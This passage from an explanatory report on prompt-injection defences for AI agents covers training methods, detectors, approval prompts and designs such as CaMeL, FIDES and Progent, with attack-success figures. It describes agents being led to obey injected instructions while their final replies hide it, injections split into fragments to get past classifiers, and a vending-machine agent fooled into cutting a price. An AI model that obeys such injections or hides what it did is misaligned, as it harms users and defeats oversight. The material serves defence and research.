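A builder should treat saving a note as a write action and block it in any session that has read untrusted content. If a feature needs to save notes in those sessions, the software can record the source of each note, show new notes to the user and delete them after a set time. A user may still approve an injected note that looks like a reasonable preference, such as always putting support messages first in a summary.

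### Why the final reply is poor evidence of what an agent did

In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether users could tell from an agent's final reply that an attack had succeeded. In August 2026, they ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task on four older models, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They called a successful attack covert if the final reply gave no sign of it, and overt if the reply revealed it.

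They also wrote an attack meant to stay hidden. They worded it as a follow-up request from the user and included an instruction to return to the original task afterwards. The table gives the share of the 949 scenarios in which the attacker's task succeeded, and the share in which it succeeded without a trace in the reply. The last two columns give the same figures with Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's task before the software runs it.

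| Model | Succeeded | Hidden | Succeeded, with Task Shield | Hidden, with Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, but those that still succeeded were more likely to be hidden. On GPT-4o mini, the share of successful attacks that were hidden rose from just under half to about three quarters. Builders who add such a defence can't conclude that no incidents occurred just because they hear of none.

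Lee and colleagues argue that an attack is more likely to stay covert if the agent finishes with the user's task, because its final reply tends to describe the last thing it did. They examined 2,087 successful attacks that used earlier methods. In 68% of the covert cases, the agent had returned to the user's task after the attacker's, while in 71% of the overt cases it had stopped after the attacker's. When they changed those earlier attacks to also tell the agent to return to the user's task, the covert rate rose for every attack and model tested, by up to 23.7 percentage points.

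Some attacks stayed hidden without that instruction. An older attack that imitated an urgent note from the user succeeded in 41.8% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 34.7% were covert. The exact rates are weak evidence about current models, and a language model did most of the sorting into covert and overt, while people checked only part of it. Each test was also a single exchange in which the user saw only the final reply. Users have a better chance of noticing an attack in products that display tool calls as they happen, if they watch the calls.

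### Asking the user to approve an action

Approval has to come before the action, and the approval request should show what the software is about to do. The software should take the recipient, the full text and any web address directly from the tool call, because injected text can also influence an explanation written by the model.

The software also needs to verify that a person gave the approval. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security company Manifold found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. Another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold considered the flaw more serious for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because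 Claude then read the data silently.

Even genuine approval weakens with repetition, and people tend to look for ways to stop the questions. Smith (2026) explains in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* that when developers choose "don't ask again" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, their choice becomes a standing rule, which can include a command and any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets that such approvals had exposed in 1,994 public repositories.

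Those leaks show that a decision made to save a few seconds can have effects long afterwards, although they involved no prompt injection and the count doesn't measure what share of developers choose the option or stop reading requests. A standing approval is also risky in an integration that reads comments, because it can cover a later call that an attacker has caused. If a product offers the option, it should limit the approval to one session and to the exact details approved, and never extend it to payments, public posts or new recipients.

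Users are probably more likely to read each approval request carefully when they see fewer of them. A builder can let the software handle harmless actions automatically, block actions the feature never needs, and ask for approval only for the few that depend on the user's judgement.

### Controls for the channel assistant

The channel assistant can keep its summaries, links and replies if the builder divides the work. The summary session receives the comments but has no tools and no access to unpublished titles. The application shows the summary as plain text, without images, and its code builds any link to a comment from that comment's number.

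The model writes each reply in a separate session that receives one comment and the owner's general instructions. The code sets where the reply will appear, and the model supplies only the wording. The 5 injected comments in a month can therefore influence at most the replies to those 5 comments, whereas a single injection could influence every reply if all the comments shared one context.

If the assistant answered one comment in ten, the owner would still have about 1,000 replies a month to approve. Suppose nine in ten of these are simple thanks. The owner can write a short list of thank-you messages in advance, and the model can choose one by number without the owner's approval. This leaves about 100 original replies a month, or 3 or 4 a day, which an owner can realistically read. The code can also reject any draft that contains a web address.

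| Route | Control | What an injected comment might still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished titles | Keep them out of both sessions | Nothing through this route |
| Images and links in a summary | Plain text, with links built by code | The owner copies a malicious address by hand |
| Standard replies | The model picks from the owner's list | The wrong thank-you message |
| Original replies | One comment per session, no web addresses, owner's approval | A misleading reply that the owner approves |
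| Saved summaries | Store them for the owner, never for the model | A false summary stays in the archive |

If the owner wants help with the title of an unpublished video, the assistant can open a new session that contains no comments. The new session should not include the earlier summary, even if including it would make the conversation feel more natural.

These controls don't protect the summary itself, so a comment could still get the model to omit complaints or begin with a false message from YouTube. The application can print a fixed line above every summary, outside the model's control, saying that an AI wrote the summary from public comments and that YouTube never sends notices there. The owner may stop noticing the line after a few weeks, but a forged notice would at least appear below a statement that contradicts it.

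## What model training and filters can block

The model's training largely determines how much a hostile comment can distort the channel assistant's summary. A filter can also remove the comment before the model reads it, or stop a suspicious answer afterwards.

### Training examples that contain injections

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a context with a target answer, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more likely. To teach resistance to prompt injection, developers include an injection in the context and a target answer that ignores it.

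*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, used this method to teach a model to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. For a comment summariser, an example might contain the owner's request and a tool result with twenty comments, one of which tells the model to write a poem instead. The target answer is the summary the model would have written without that instruction. In other examples, the lower-ranked instruction doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked one, as when a user asks for an answer in Spanish, and the target answer follows it. Without such examples, a model could do well in training by ignoring every instruction outside the system prompt, including the user's.

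Chen, Piet and colleagues designed StruQ (structured queries) to change the prompt format as well as the training. Software puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate fields marked with reserved tokens, and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data so that a commenter can't forge the end of a field. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples with an extra instruction in the data field and a target answer that responded only to the instruction field. The format resembles a parameterised query, but the model has only learned from examples not to follow instructions in the data field.

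SecAlign, from an overlapping group of researchers, gives the model two answers to compare. One does what the user asked and the other obeys the injection. Training then minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(good) − Δ(bad)])

Here Δ is the change since the start of training in the log-probability the model assigns to an answer. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference between the two changes counts. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the difference grows to 20, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore lowers the loss by making the good answer more likely relative to the obedient one. Supervised fine-tuning does not use the obedient answer.

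These methods all teach by example, so they work best against attacks that resemble the examples. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks are small enough for models to overfit, learning the particular patterns in them instead of a general rule. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 on the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. A later set of direct injections imitated the target model's private reasoning, so that the model treated them as conclusions it had already reached. GPT-5.1 withstood only 5.2% of these injections, while GPT-5.6, whose training included attacks from GPT-Red, withstood 95.9%.

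Someone who has a model's weights can also search mathematically for text that defeats its training. Pandya and colleagues did this to fine-tuned defences in 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods apply only to models with openly available weights, and that later work found them less effective on larger and newer models.

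### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can broaden the examples by having another AI model write them, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityBrief, an automated attacker generated injections aimed at sensitive information, and DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request.

OpenAI took the idea much further with GPT-Red, an internal model it described in July 2026. It is an automated red-teamer, meaning that it attacks systems so that their developers can find weaknesses first. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve by competing:

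1. The training software picks an ordinary task, a defender model and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the text.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider couldn't reach, and GPT-Red earns nothing for them.
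4. The software inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
5. The software updates both models, and the process starts again.

The defender has to finish the task because a model that did nothing would be safe but useless. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders because in early runs against only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This training used about as much computing power as the later training of a recent GPT-5 model.

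In a replica of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it sent the real agent a message with invented details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. The Ask Studio comment used a similar disguise.

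OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training generalized, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also excluded some types of task from training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities did not decline and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests.

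### What the companies report

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published figures for models released in 2026. The table combines results from OpenAI and Google researchers with figures from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported the Claude Opus 5 figures, and the agency Digital Applied (2026) reported the Claude Fable 5 figure. "Extra safeguards" means defences outside the model, such as filters.

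| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 | Replica of the contest, attacked by GPT-Red | Several, averaged | Off | Under 4% |
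| GPT-5.6 | Human attacks from the contest, replayed | Fixed attacks | Unclear | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 simulated tool tasks | Up to 150 | Off | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same 100 tasks | Up to 320 | Off | 34% |

The Claude and GPT results date from June and July 2026 and don't cover either company's newest model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

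The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differ in difficulty. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time when testers replay attacks from Gray Swan's contest. Gemini 4 Argon's 34%, the highest figure in the table, comes from a much harder test, in which 16 AI agents shared notes and revised their attacks up to 320 times per scenario. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also vary widely. The version called Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, while GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and nearly half of the attacks in the held-back tests.

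Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance of success would rise to about 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The 78.6% figure is lower because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

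An attack success rate can also be per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, that attacker would succeed in only 0.41% of scenarios.

The strength of the attacker also matters. When Google's researchers used three weaker Gemini models to write attacks against Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded within 150 queries in any of the 100 scenarios. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios. A test with a weak attacker can therefore make a model look invulnerable, and a company's result will become outdated as attackers get access to better models.

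Safeguards outside the model cut Opus 4.6's attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that layering Opus 5's training with two other defences brings attack success down to "~0". That figure applies to a whole product, and a builder who connects the same model to a plugin may not get the other two defences.

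Finally, the tests set different goals for the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues used harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring request, to measure whether the model obeyed instructions in tool output without crediting it for recognising a dangerous action. This makes their test harder to pass than one where the attacker tries to steal passwords, but probably closer to the comment summariser's problem, since a false notice at the top of a summary also looks fairly harmless.

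Comparisons within a single test are more useful. Across Google's 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries in each, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34, while the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted in between 1 and 5. Google was testing its own model against competitors, but it had built its library of attack strategies against an older Gemini, which should if anything have favoured the competitors. Builders who choose a cheaper or open model may lose much of the protection reported in the headline figures.

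A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded slightly less often against Opus 5 (2.0%) than against Fable 5 (2.8%).

### Detectors

A detector is a separate check for signs of an injection. The usual kind is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. It reads each comment before the main model does and scores how likely the comment is to contain an attack. A probe reads the main model's internal activity instead. Other detectors monitor the main model's behaviour, as Task Shield does with tool calls.

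The builder also has to decide what the application does when it detects an injection. According to Google, Gemini in Google Workspace, the company's office software, warns the user and sometimes leaves out only the malicious content. At other times it uses none of the user's content, so one bad message may stop it from summarising a set of emails. That is cautious for email, but in a comment section it would let any viewer switch off the summary by posting an obvious injection, so it is better to drop only that comment.

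Detectors for comments face a problem of base rates, because nearly all comments are harmless. Suppose the channel assistant's classifier catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments. In a month with 10,000 comments, 5 of them malicious, the average result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
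| Total | 104.7 | 9,895.3 | 10,000 |

About 105 comments trigger an alarm, and fewer than 5 of them are malicious, so a flagged comment has about a 4.5% chance (4.75 / 104.7) of containing an injection. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one harmless comment in 2,100.

Whether this matters depends on what happens to flagged comments. If the software leaves them out of the summary, the owner loses about 1% of the harmless comments, which will rarely change the overall picture. If the owner has to review them, 105 a month is only 3 or 4 a day, but about 21 in every 22 will be harmless, and after a few weeks the owner may start dismissing them all. Banning flagged commenters automatically would be unfair.

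False alarms may also be more common for some kinds of comments and sites. A classifier could easily mistake a viewer's angry demand, a quotation from an official notice or a joke about AI for an injection. On a channel about AI security, the rate might be far above 1%. On a shop's review page, the filter could remove more complaints than praise if complaints contain more commands. Builders should measure false alarms on the comments their own applications read, and show the owner the removed comments as plain text, without passing them through the model.

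If a classifier catches 95% of injections and an application receives 5 a month, the chance that at least one gets through in a month is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. Over a year, with 60 injections, the chance is about 95%.

An injection that gets past the classifier still has to work on the model. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text. At that rate, the assistant had a 91% chance of following at least one in a year. If the classifier and the model failed independently, only 0.195% of injections would get past both, and the yearly chance would fall to about 11%.

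The assumption of independence is reasonable for generic injections, but it fails when an attacker picks a target. A request worded as a polite notice to a human reader may get past the classifier for the same reason that the model follows it, as the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and someone who posts 20 independent variations has a 64% chance of getting at least one past a classifier that catches 95% of injections.

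### Injections in fragments

A classifier that reads comments one at a time can miss an attack split across several of them. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction split into incomplete pieces across a long text could mislead agents when another passage encouraged them to combine the pieces. They ran the attack on seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, and revised it after each failure for up to 129 runs.

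On average, the split attacks succeeded in 61.4% of cases, compared with 32.8% for complete instructions refined by the same process. The gain varied widely by model. Success rose from 9.9% to 71.6% on Qwen-3.6-27B, a small open model, but hardly changed on the older GPT-4.1. On a version of GPT-5.6 called Luna, it rose from 1.2% to 8.6%, and to 14.8% when the surrounding text was longer. Splitting likely helps because training examples mostly contain complete instructions, which would make fragments unfamiliar even to a well-trained model.

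Comment sections suit this attack in that they can supply the text that surrounds the fragments. On the four models for which the researchers removed that text, the fragments never worked without it. The main test used 8,000 tokens of surrounding text, which 200 comments of 40 tokens each would supply. An attacker can also post more than one comment. In a separate test, fragments spread across different tool results still worked, with an average success rate of up to 47.6%.

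The experiment did not include detectors, so it doesn't show how many split attacks a classifier would miss. When the researchers deleted one fragment from attacks that had worked, success fell to between 0% and 29%, depending on the model and setting, so a filter that caught any one fragment would often be enough. A detector that monitors behaviour could also help, because sending a file to a stranger looks the same however the instruction arrived. It would be less useful against a summary that omits complaints, because such a summary looks normal to anyone who hasn't read the comments.

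### Lower risk without a guarantee

Unlike restrictions on tools, training and filters can protect free text. No permission setting can make a summary fair, because the model has to read the comments and choose the words. Training also requires nothing of the builder beyond choosing a resistant model, and the builder can add a classifier to an existing plugin without redesigning it.

The objection to training and filters is that neither is a security boundary, meaning a limit that holds whatever the attacker writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. It supports work on more resistant models but argues that this work is not enough on its own. Kurakin and colleagues,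 who work for a company that trains such models, reach much the same conclusion.

This objection is decisive for actions with serious consequences. An attack success rate of 2% after 15 attempts is impressive progress, but it is still too high for these actions, particularly because an attacker can often practise first by installing the same plugin on their own channel.

It matters less for a summary, where an imperfect defence is usually the only one available. The channel owner can tolerate an occasional distorted summary more easily than a leaked title or a scam posted to subscribers. The builder can therefore choose a model that resists injection, leave flagged comments out of the summary and list them underneath.

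## Designs that limit what a comment can cause

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey a hostile comment, and other designs limit what can happen when it does obey one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and apply them to ten kinds of application, including a booking assistant and a tool for screening job applicants. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this for a general-purpose agent built on current language models, so each design restricts the agent to a narrower job.

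### Fixed menus and plans made in advance

The most restrictive design is the action selector. The developer writes a list of allowed actions, and the model only matches the user's request to one of them. A shop's service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The software shows the result directly to the customer, and the model never sees it. Because the model never reads reviews, a hostile review can't influence it, but the chatbot also can't do anything that isn't on the developer's list.

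The channel assistant's list of thank-you messages is a looser menu of this kind, because there the model reads a comment before it chooses.

A more flexible design lets the model use outside content but makes it choose its actions before reading any. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, the model commits to two tool calls, first reading today's calendar and then emailing the result to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. It can still change what the email says, because that text comes from the calendar.

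When an assistant commits to a plan, the plan has to fix details such as the folder or the recipient as well as the list of tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tidies a user's files and has committed to only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Injected text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

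### A reader without tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools, and the developer assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

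Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the label and outputs a command for the quarantined model to summarise VAR1. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, and the privileged model outputs a command to display VAR2 on the user's screen. An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools.

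Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is one of those categories and then safely pass it to the privileged model.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Untrusted text can easily get through when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection planted in a database that passes from one agent to a second, which handles email. The second agent's privileged model reads the injected instruction directly and can then send private data to the attacker.

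The pattern has another gap even when the developer makes no mistakes. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the document's name and Bob's address are both in meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Anyone who can write in the notes can try to make it return a different address. If this works, the assistant still follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker.

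### CaMeL, one request from start to finish

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap by tagging each value with its source and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose that email contains an injection that passes off the attacker's address as Bob's. The request then goes through these steps:

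1. The planner, a privileged model, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to whatever address comes back. The planner has already written the subject and the message.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
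3. The quarantined reader receives the email and the question. The injection fools it, and it returns the attacker's address. The program requires an answer in the form of an email address, and this one qualifies.
4. The interpreter records that the address was derived from the email, which makes the address untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy, which allows email only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address isn't one, so the software asks the user to approve the message or blocks it.

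The attack fools a model but fails unless the user approves the unfamiliar address. The attacker could do slightly better by naming another of the user's trusted contacts. The reminder would then pass the check and go to the wrong colleague, which is a nuisance but leaks very little.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. With OpenAI's older o3 model, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. The protected agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended one.

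CaMeL's developers also found ways to leak data from it through side channels, in which an observer learns from how a program behaves rather than from what it sends. In one, the attacker causes an error that stops the program early only when a private value meets some condition. Anyone who can see whether the later steps ran then learns something about that value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, because its error handling makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

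### Labels on data and permissions for tools

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before any model reads the email. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the planner keep making decisions as it works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts both as implementations of Willison's two-model pattern.

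FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Cai may read one document and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cai may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

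FIDES then lets the agent take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, and send information only to people whom the label lists as readers. It keeps the planner's context trusted by replacing untrusted results with variable names, as in Willison's design.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what an email says to choose the next step, for example when the user wants a calendar entry if anyone has asked for a meeting. In FIDES, the quarantined model can answer that question only with yes or no. The software enforces this through constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens that fit a set format. A hostile email can still influence the planner through this one-bit answer, but the answer can't carry an instruction. The builder can decide that this is safe enough for creating a calendar entry.

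On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text alone was not enough. The tests left out constrained decoding, so they don't measure how well the yes-or-no answers work. This table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

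| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the drop in completed tasks caused by the rules, except in travel, where the rules let agents use many tools even after reading untrusted text. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

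*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts an agent's tools instead of tracking data. A list of rules sets which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. For instance, a rule may let the agent post on Slack only to Alice. Software checks every call against the list and blocks any call the list doesn't allow.

In Progent, a language model writes the first rules for what the agent may do, based on the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program compares the old and new rules by exact logic. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, they take effect automatically. Any wider permission needs approval, so an injection that fools the rule-writing model can produce at most a request for approval. On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test software approved every request.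 When a person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

Progent is much easier to add to an existing product because it can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools. CaMeL requires the developer to rebuild the agent around the interpreter, and FIDES requires a new planner and labels for every source of data. In return, CaMeL and FIDES can catch attacks that Progent misses. If Progent's rules allow a Slack message to Alice, the message goes through even if its text came from a private file that an injection told the agent to open.

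Adding only part of such a system may achieve very little. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent into checks on the commands an agent runs. In tests on five models, neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success. The paper notes that this result applies only to its adaptations, and its version of CaMeL had no interpreter or quarantined model.

The operating system can also enforce limits. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, which runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Argus compares the user's request with what the agent's programs do, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. When an operation doesn't fit the request, Argus stops that operation and notifies the agent, which can then continue with the task.

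In tests with four recent models, Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, with a range of 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents still completed at least 96.8% of their tasks. Argus is useful extra protection for an agent that runs commands on the builder's own machine, but it would do little to protect the channel assistant. An honest reply and a scam reach the video site over the same kind of connection, so an operating system can't easily distinguish them.

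### Rebuilding the channel assistant

The weakest part of the channel assistant is still its summary, which one model writes after reading all the comments together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar assistant that reads shop reviews and recommends products. They suggest using a separate model call to read each review and report on fixed categories, such as price or ease of use, and then using software to combine the reports.

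The same approach works for comments. The owner first writes a list of themes, for example:

- sound
- editing
- the presenter
- advertising
- a question
- a request for a future video
- spam
- anything else

The reader is a model with no tools and no access to the channel's private data. In each call, it receives one comment and returns a theme from the list, a sentiment score from −2 to +2, and the comment's number. The code checks that the theme and score are allowed and that the number matches the comment it sent. It then counts the results and displays a table where the owner can click a theme to read the original comments as plain text.

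With eight themes and five scores, a comment can produce only 8 × 5 = 40 different results, or about 5.3 bits of information. No other model reads the comment or anything written by the reader. The next table shows how this affects attacks on the summary.

| What the attacker wants | Result |
|---|---|
| A false notice from YouTube at the top of the summary | Stopped, because the reader can't return a sentence |
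| A link or image that carries a private title | Stopped, because the reader has no titles and can't return an address |
| A summary that leaves out other people's complaints | Stopped, because the reader sees only the attacker's comment |
| An instruction split across several comments | Stopped, because no two comments share a context |
| A false theme or score for the attacker's own comment | Still possible |
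| A count skewed by many comments | Still possible |
| A lie that the owner reads in the original comment | Still possible, but it appears under the commenter's name |

A false score matters less in a theme with more comments. Suppose 400 comments mention the sound, with an average score of −1. If the month's 5 injected comments are all filed under sound with a score of +2, the average rises only to (−400 + 10) / 405, or about −0.96. An attacker would need 200 such comments to bring it to zero. But if only 10 comments mention a sponsor, also with an average of −1, the same 5 injected comments bring that average to zero.

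Two hundred false compliments would have the same effect, so the injection gives the attacker no advantage over ordinary fake comments. The builder can make both attacks harder by counting each account once per theme and showing how many accounts a figure is based on. This stops someone from inflating a figure by posting the same thing 200 times from one account, but it doesn't stop someone who controls 200 accounts.

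The redesign costs more to run because it reads each comment in a separate call. If the instructions take 300 tokens and the average comment 40, then 10,000 calls a month use 3.4 million input tokens. Reading the comments in batches of 200 would use about 415,000, roughly an eighth as many. A smaller, cheaper model can probably do the sorting. It may be easier to mislead, but each mistake would affect only one entry in the table.

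The owner also loses the readable paragraph that made the assistant attractive. A second model can write a replacement from the table, which contains none of the commenters' words. That paragraph could report that complaints about sound have doubled since last month, but not that viewers are complaining about a hum in the left speaker. The owner has to open the comments to learn that.

Comments on new subjects will end up under "anything else" until the owner reads some of them and adds a theme. If a model suggested new themes after reading the comments, a commenter could try to get a fake message from YouTube support onto the list. A model can safely suggest themes if it sees only the owner's description of the channel.

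### Lost usefulness

The loss is much greater for many assistants. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Each requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, and outside text includes instructions that it needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Without a defence, three of the four models in the main comparison completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%. The four models completed no tasks with CaMeL and between 3% and 25% with Progent.

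CaMeL scored zero because it writes its program before reading anything, so the program can't include a step that only a later web page reveals. Progent lets its rules change, but the model writing the rules made mistakes when there were many tools to choose from. These mistakes accumulated over a long task until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL did far better on AgentDojo, partly because only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks need a change of plan, by Li and colleagues' count.

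This is a strong objection to using these designs for a general-purpose assistant. It matters much less for a comment summariser, which does the same job every time and never needs to follow a commenter's instructions, so the developer can write the plan once as ordinary code. Applications between these two cases are harder. A user may reasonably want an assistant to read an email and act on what it asks, and Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for such defences. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but the user may do so without reading the request.

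### Policies that are hard to write

A security rule has to be strict enough to stop attacks without breaking the product. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permission system and that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend on rules written by hand, which people can easily get wrong.

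Labels have the same weakness. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Most systems also trust whatever the user enters, which is a mistake if the user has pasted in a stranger's text.

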